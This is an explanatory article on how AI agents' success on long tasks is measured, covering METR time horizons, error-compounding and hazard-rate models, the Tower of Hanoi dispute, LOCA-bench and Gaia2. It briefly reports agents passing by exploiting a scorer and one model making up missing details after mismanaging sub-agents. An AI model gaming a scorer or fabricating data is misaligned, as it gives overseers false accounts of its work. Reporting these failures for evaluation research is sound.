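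2. It chooses a harness on a small set of practice tasks and then runs the agent on each test task, in six independent runs according to its current description. (A METR analysis from March 2026 gives eight as the typical number.) Each run passes or fails. Reviewers check for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer and regrade them if necessary.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

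The curve is

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one problem don't dominate the result. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

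80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting 137 and 25 minutes into the last formula gives a β of about 0.81. The curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

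The figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 is a level of task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long the model can work on its own. The agent usually finishes such a task much faster. The figure also doesn't cover everything an employee does in two hours. METR timed people who had never seen the code before, so it compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project would finish sooner, and the same job would count as a shorter task.

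### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

An average success rate can hide the fact that a model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, as it partly did for GPT-4o on τ-bench. METR found this pattern with GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

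On about two-thirds of tasks near the horizon, the six runs either all succeeded or all failed. If length alone set the difficulty, each run would have an even chance of success, and six independent runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). So something other than length decides most of the outcomes near the horizon. It could be the reasoning a task requires, but it could just as well be a piece of knowledge the model has or lacks, or a fault in the task. The breakdown doesn't distinguish between these.

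Even on average, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the models barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart thus doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

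Horizons differ much more between fields. According to one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, horizons on math are similar to those on software, but horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A model can therefore fail a screen task that takes a person two minutes and complete a programming task that takes a person several hours, even when the programming task requires harder reasoning.

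Even within programming, the choice of tasks strongly affects the results. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and got 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about six times METR's figure, and 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours of work. The METR author says he still doesn't know why.

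How precisely the instructions specify the work seems to be one factor. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rewrote existing programs, including one of 16,000 lines, and completed work that would take a person weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) judged that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. At the time, the best model's horizon on METR's own suite was about 12 hours.

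### How far to trust a horizon

METR is blunter about the limits of its chart than most people who cite it. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, which has too few tasks that the best models fail. Version 1.1 had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but the suite has none longer than about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

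When an ordinary benchmark saturates, every model scores near the maximum. A time horizon has no maximum, so its confidence interval widens instead. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail the same tasks, but a lead of 10% or 20% still means very little.

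According to METR's March 2026 analysis, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public barely changed most models' 50% horizons, but it cut Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mostly from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other optimization problems. If this strength explains the RE-Bench scores, skill at one kind of work added almost five hours to what looks like a general measure.

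The choice of curve also affects the 50% horizon, and can even lower it when a model performs better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A mistake in the original fitting procedure, which METR corrected in March 2026, had inflated these horizons by a smaller amount.

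METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. The tasks labeled as longest are probably shorter than their labels on average, because the highest values in any noisy set of measurements tend to be overestimates. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, with a very wide margin of error.

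Leaving out failed human attempts biases the figures the other way. METR excludes them partly because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task, but an unsuccessful eight-hour attempt suggests that the task takes longer than eight hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation in the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon, unless the errors grow with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule that out, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

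### Longer and more open-ended tasks

Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off to do one. The times for longer tasks are therefore more often guesses, as Cotra notes. She also wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down for work that takes several weeks.

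METR published new results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities in the rest of their title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes tasks that are much longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that the longest tasks within reach of models like GPT-6 Astra would now keep a person busy for about five working days, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The long-run trend had been one doubling every six or seven months.

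Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks require judgment that a test program can't check, and neither needs to be long by any of the four measures. A suite with only automatically gradable tasks would not have revealed this weakness, however long its tasks were.

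Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the same selection makes the headline horizons badly misleading about real work. He compared extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into horizons instead of using direct measurements. Impossible tasks can also sharply lower an 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent can't exceed 80% success if a fifth of the tasks employees give it can't be done. But METR's own experiments point in the same direction. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

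## Why models fail when tasks get longer

Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizon is based on this pattern. Longer tasks may require harder reasoning, but success would fall even if every step stayed equally easy, because more steps give a model more chances to make a mistake.

### Small errors add up

Suppose that a task has t steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If p stays the same throughout and the mistakes are independent of each other, then

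P(success) = p^t

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out how long a task can get before the chance of success drops to some level s. Taking logarithms of p^t = s gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon in steps is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
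| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a single-step benchmark, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress seem to slow while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing fast. A wide gap between two models on a long task may therefore come from a very small difference in per-step accuracy.

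None of the formula's three assumptions holds for real agents. For instance, agents correct some of their mistakes, as when a coding agent runs its tests, sees that an edit was wrong and tries again. If an agent fixes half of its mistakes, 99% accuracy per step is effectively 99.5%, and the 50% horizon doubles to 138 steps.

Mistakes also come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, gives the example of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad behaviour and rarely got out. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context window was. The survey therefore treats independent compounding as a baseline for comparison, not an established law. The remaining assumption, constant accuracy, fails in Sinha and colleagues'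 own experiments.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows the concept of a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment for an agent that hasn't failed yet. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

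P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit across models was worse. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, compared with about three times under a constant hazard.

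Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, after another researcher fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that every model had a k below 1, with values clustered around 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. He concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

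Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent succeeds on 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. On two-hour tasks the rates are 71% and 0.4%, or 36% overall. If every task had the same constant hazard, the two-hour rate would be 45% squared, or about 20%. The overall curve looks as if the hazard falls during a task, although in this example it is constant within each one. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

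Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example above, both chances are 36%. If the hazard fell during a task, failure would be less likely in the second hour than in the first, so the model would be more likely to succeed once at the two-hour task than twice at the one-hour task.

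Zhao used this relationship to analyse METR's public data and found no model whose results clearly indicated a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five leading models indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, whether the results indicated a rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been paid to time, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

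The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task, which nobody can check with these data. If it isn't, an apparently rising hazard may only mean that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a human. So a constant hazard within each task remains possible, and Ord withdrew more than the evidence required. His newer curve may still be better for forecasting average success on a mix of tasks like METR's, because that doesn't depend on what happens inside a task. But it is no help with very high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve, even though the two fit the data about equally well.

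### Keeping a running sum

METR's tasks require both planning and execution, so curves fitted to them can't show whether models fail because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan. Sinha and colleagues built a test that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. If the first turn gives "apple" (12) and the second gives "river" (−40), the correct answers are 12 and then −28. Adding turns or giving more words per turn makes the task longer.

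In the main experiment, models from 2025 received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

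Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just the result of early mistakes carrying over into later totals. To test whether it came from the growing length of the prompt or from the mistakes in it, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

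Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect in this condition. But when the researchers planted more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, including in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

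Thinking before each answer removed the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because they no longer see their thinking from earlier turns and so approach each turn afresh. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models without thinking, which works here because the task depends only on the last total. Prompting models to check their earlier answers had mixed results.

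Thinking also greatly increased how many words a model could handle in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add more than six numbers with at least 80% accuracy. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These are all 2025 models, and GPT-5's fivefold lead over the runner-up suggests that such figures go out of date quickly.

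The test cleanly separates execution from planning and knowledge. Whether it also separates execution from reasoning is debatable, because adding two numbers arguably counts as reasoning. Few people would conclude that a model can't reason because it made a mistake in the fifteenth addition, but the model would still fail a long agentic task that depended on that sum.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agentic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined failed attempts and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). But an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do better, so repetition alone doesn't show that the earlier mistake caused the later ones.

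A newer experiment shows that a single error in the history can ruin a run without making the model more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model's tasks included numbering it, adding two integers and flagging any code it had seen before. When Serval raised one of the model's own record numbers by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. By the measure that Sinha and colleagues use, every later count would be correct, because each number was one more than the last. When Serval repeated the correct number before each message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

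Without interference, the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Its errors in flagging repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It missed many repeats of codes last seen 150 or more records earlier, and it increasingly flagged new codes as repeats. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in all 20 runs but had no detectable effect on the additions. Even in one simple task, greater length and added text harmed different skills, which a single score for the whole run would not have shown.

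### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning itself breaks down on long problems. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks. The model had to write out every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

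On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at eight (255 moves). Near the point of collapse, they also began using fewer tokens to reason, although most had used only a fraction of the 64,000 available. Putting an algorithm for the solution in the prompt did not improve performance. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general reasoning abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

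The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), whose arguments vary widely in strength. One is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to solve a tower of 12 disks but not 13. But most models collapsed before nine disks, so the limit can't be the cause, as Lawsen acknowledges. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which also uses the Tower of Hanoi, likewise reports that token limits were not the main constraint.

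Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop early, and cites an output that breaks off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This probably explains some failures, but it doesn't explain illegal moves in the middle of a list. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the error and shows that, for N pairs and a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Removing the invalid results doesn't remove the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

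Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. In a small preliminary test, they did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. An agent with a tool for running code could therefore have solved towers far larger than those at which accuracy reportedly collapsed. Lawsen takes this as evidence of intact reasoning, which goes too far, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can reproduce from memory. But the test does show that a model can specify a complete solution even when it can't write out all the moves without error.

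Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as failed execution, since the models follow a correct plan for many moves before they go wrong. The compounding formula supports this interpretation for the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant accuracy per move it roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to an accuracy of 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it would solve 3% of the nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of the ten-disk ones. Plotted against the number of disks, these success rates look like a sudden breakdown, even though accuracy per move stays the same.

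The algorithm experiment is also consistent with this reading, because a model that already knows the method gains little from seeing it again. This applies only to the Tower of Hanoi. For the checkers puzzle, the researchers supplied a trial-and-error search algorithm, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding the solution.

Careless execution doesn't explain all the results. If the accuracy per move were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it broke a rule by about the fourth move, which is too early for small slips to have added up. That puzzle requires the model to find a sequence of moves that satisfies several constraints at once, so failing at it is better evidence of weak planning or reasoning.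 Shojaee and colleagues point out that River Crossing puzzles of this size may be rare on the web, in which case the models had fewer examples to recall from training.

The Tower of Hanoi results are therefore poor evidence of a limit on reasoning, and the results on solvable River Crossing puzzles are somewhat better. Both sets of results concern models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's result on the running sum suggests that the limits on execution rose considerably within months.

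### When the environment grows

The puzzles and the running sum give the model all the information it needs. An agent usually has to search for that information first, which fills its context with tool results. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how agents perform when there is more to search. In one task, the agent has to collect the details of a student's final exams from a course website and emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but a generator can add more courses, announcements and emails, including irrelevant ones and special cases such as courses without an exam.

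The benchmark has 15 such tasks at seven sizes, from 8,000 (8K) to 256,000 (256K) tokens. The size is the total length of the tool results an agent would have to read. Each task has five random versions, so every model makes 75 attempts per size. A program checks the final state of the environment. The table shows the success rate and context window of five of the seven models.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
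|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Size affects the ranking as well as the scores. Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 24 points at 8K and trails it by about 5 at 128K, although with 75 attempts the smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

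Part of the decline comes from limited context windows. When the history no longer fit, the harness dropped the oldest part, and Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had to repeat tool calls to recover the lost information. Context limits can't explain all of the decline, because Gemini 3 Flash has a context window of over a million tokens and its score still fell from 64% to 17%.

The amount of work also grows with the environment. A student with more courses has more exams, and one wrong entry fails the task. If a 64K environment contains eight times as many entries as an 8K one, and the accuracy per entry stays the same, the extra entries alone would reduce Opus 4.5's score from 96% to 72%. It scored 65%, so the longer context may have done little further harm up to 64K. The same calculation would reduce GPT-5.2's score from 72% to 7%, but it scored 52%. GPT-5.2 probably failed certain tasks at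 every size and did well on the others, the same unevenness that complicates Ord's curves. LOCA-bench keeps the instructions fixed, but it doesn't separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of more work.

Zeng and colleagues also read the trajectories and describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in small environments:

- Agents failed to combine information from several sources. In the exam task, one ignored the emails and never looked up which exam belonged to which course.
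- They forgot instructions. One agent had orders to keep a file's column names and changed them anyway.
- They stopped exploring too soon. One fetched the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found no match and concluded that there was none.
- They distorted facts that they had already found. One read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

Only some of these are reasoning failures. Copying 1.61 as 2.46 is an execution error, while concluding that a shop has no matching product after seeing less than half of its catalogue is a bad inference. Zeng and colleagues don't report how common each kind was, but premature stopping seems to have been widespread. Beyond 96K, most models' tool calls levelled off even though the amount to read kept growing.

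Better management of the context recovered some of the loss. At 128K, deleting old tool results once the context passed a set length raised the scores of the three models tested this way by less than three points each, which is within the range of chance. Letting the model write code that calls the tools helped much more, raising GPT-5.2 from 38.7% to 49.3%, Gemini 3 Flash from 21.3% to 30.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%. The code can go through every page of a catalogue and return only the matching products, which keeps the rest out of the context. Like the program for the Tower of Hanoi, it also does the repetitive work without slips.

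The feature raised Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0% in the version by Zeng and colleagues, and to 49.3% in Anthropic's own version. Anthropic's full agent harness lowered the score from 34.0% to 26.7%. The harness let Opus 4.5 delegate work to other agents, and on some tasks the model launched many without the tools they needed. It then had to start again with much of its context used up, and it made up some of the missing details.

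## Environments that change while the agent works

LOCA-bench makes the environment larger, but only the agent's actions change it. Most agentic benchmarks work this way. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous, because they change only when the model acts, not while it reasons. Even Vending-Bench, which simulates a year of trading, is synchronous. Meta's *ARE* (2025) points out that the simulation's clock advances only when the agent does something, and that all new events arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

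In real use, fares rise, customers change their minds and web pages move while an agent is working. Benchmarks that include such changes test abilities that synchronous benchmarks leave out. Their scores are also harder to interpret, since an agent can fail because it is slow, is never told about a change, or faces different events from the other agents.

### Kinds of change

The table sorts changes by their source, using the flight from Lisbon to Berlin as the example.

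| Source | Example | What the agent must do | Which part is reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | The booking uses up most of the travel budget | Update its picture of the situation | Inferring effects that the tool result doesn't mention |
| The user | The traveller moves the trip to 13 March | Replan | Working out which earlier steps still hold |
| The clock | The fare goes up at noon | Wait, or act before the deadline | Deciding when to check and how long to think |
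| Faults in tools | The search times out | Retry or find another way | Telling a passing fault from a lasting one |
| New versions of tools or policies | The search now takes airport codes instead of city names | Read the new description and change the call | Little if the description is accurate, more if it is out of date |
| Drift on live websites | The airline has moved its baggage page | Notice, and look elsewhere | Judging whether old information still holds |

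Whether an agent notices a change often depends on the harness. If a fare changes and the harness adds a message about it to the prompt, the agent doesn't have to detect the change itself. Otherwise, it has to think of checking the fare again. When changes happen on a timer, the agent's speed also matters, though speed isn't reasoning. If a page has disappeared, the agent can't recover it by reasoning.

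Once an agent knows about a change, it still has to work out what follows from it. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 tasks in which a main agent keeps working while other agents it started send back results. All nine systems completed fewer tasks when the results arrived during the work than when they arrived in a batch. Scores were lowest for duplicate reports, where the right response may be to change nothing, and for failures of the other agents. Prompting three of the main agents to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores for handling results by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, so a reminder to replan doesn't solve the problem.

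### Gaia2 and its running clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of changing environments. It runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), Meta's platform for building simulated environments. The agent works on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and cab booking, and has 101 tools for using them. Each phone belongs to an invented person and holds at least 400,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other data.

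ARE treats everything that happens as an event with a timestamp. A designer can schedule an event for a fixed time, such as one minute after the start, or make it depend on another event, such as a friend's reply to the agent's email. In one scenario, the user wants the family's streaming password from his mother and asks the agent to pass it on to his father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks her in the chat app and looks there for her answer, but she replies by email. ARE adds a notification to the agent's prompt before its next step, and the agent has to stop searching the chats, find the password in the email and forward it.

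The clock keeps running while the model chooses its next action. If that takes 40 seconds, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and messages may arrive in the meantime. The agent can also call a tool that waits for a set time or for the next notification. During the wait, the simulation jumps from event to event, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes.

The scorer ignores actions that only read data, because there are many reasonable ways to look something up. It compares the actions that change something, called write actions, with a reference solution:

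1. The agent must have used each write tool exactly as often as the reference does.
2. Each reference action must match one of the agent's actions. Identifiers have to be the same, while another language model judges free text such as the body of an email.
3. An action that depends on another must come after it. Independent actions can come in any order.
4. If the scenario sets a delay, the action must fall between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due time.

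For example, one user asks the agent to message colleagues to find out who is ordering the cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The agent must then place the order between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after sending the messages.

These rules are stricter than τ-bench's comparison of final databases. An agent that puts a meeting on the wrong day and then corrects it can pass in τ-bench but fails in Gaia2. This strictness is useful when the mistake itself could do harm, such as by sending a wrong invitation. Gaia2's scorer also assumes that only one set of write actions solves each task, so an agent that sends the right text through the Messages app fails if the reference uses Chats. The scorer agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts.

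### Results by capability

Gaia2 has 160 scenarios for each of five capabilities. Search requires many read actions and Execution many write actions. In Ambiguity, the agent has to report that a request is contradictory or unclear. Adaptability includes events that follow from the agent's own actions, such as a friend proposing another time for a meeting. Time requires the agent to act at the right moment. Two further sets reuse 160 of these scenarios under harder conditions. In Noise, a tenth of tool calls fail at random, tool descriptions change, and ten irrelevant events arrive every minute. In Agent2Agent, the main agent has to use the apps through other agents.

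The table shows the percentage of scenarios each 2025 model solved with the same harness. "Minimal", "low" and "high" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
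| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 |

Every model in the table did worse on Adaptability than on Execution. The two sets contain different tasks, though, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of change alone. The Adaptability tasks also depend less on noticing changes than the name suggests, because by default the harness notifies the agent of new emails, messages and calendar events, and the user's request states what the agent may do if something changes. The tasks mostly test whether the agent can update its plan and ignore distracting events.

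Noise allows a somewhat better comparison because it reuses existing scenarios. GPT-5 (high) averaged 48.2% over the five original sets and scored 35.4% with noise, while Kimi K2 fell from 20.7% to 18.8%. If the reused scenarios are of average difficulty, noise lowered the stronger model's score by about 13 points and the weaker one's by about 2. Latency may have contributed, since a slower model encounters more of the irrelevant events.

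### Slow reasoning and missed deadlines

GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score but solved none of the Time scenarios. As its reasoning setting rose from minimal to high, its Execution score rose from 31.9% to 69.2%, while its Time score fell from 5.2% to zero.

To find out how much of this was latency, Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, where every action takes one second on the simulated clock however long the model thinks. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 was better than Sonnet at choosing the right actions, but the default score didn't show this because GPT-5 took too long. Even without the delay, it failed about two-thirds of the scenarios, so latency was only part of the difficulty.

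More reasoning doesn't always make an agent act later. Claude 4 Sonnet's thinking mode raised its Execution score from 57.9% to 62.1% and left its Time score about the same, at 8.5%. According to Froger and colleagues, the thinking version wrote more per step but needed fewer steps.

Part of the latency comes from the provider, not the model. When Meta ran the scenarios in real time, scores were lower, largely because providers limited how often the agent could send requests. *ARE* omits those results because nobody could reproduce them. In the default mode, the simulation pauses during each request and then adds the time that the successful response took. This excludes time spent on failed requests, but the remaining time still depends on the provider's hardware, so the same model could meet more deadlines on faster chips without reasoning any better.

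Gaia2's harness also adds delay because it delivers notifications only between steps, so a model that starts a long chain of reasoning can't receive notice of an urgent email until it finishes. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by letting existing models take in corrections and new images while they are still reasoning, without extra training. Some Time scenarios also require several actions within a narrow window, which is difficult for a harness that makes one call at a time. Froger and colleagues tried a version that makes calls in parallel, which saved a lot of time but changed success rates on the Execution and Time scenarios by only −6.3 to +3.0 points.

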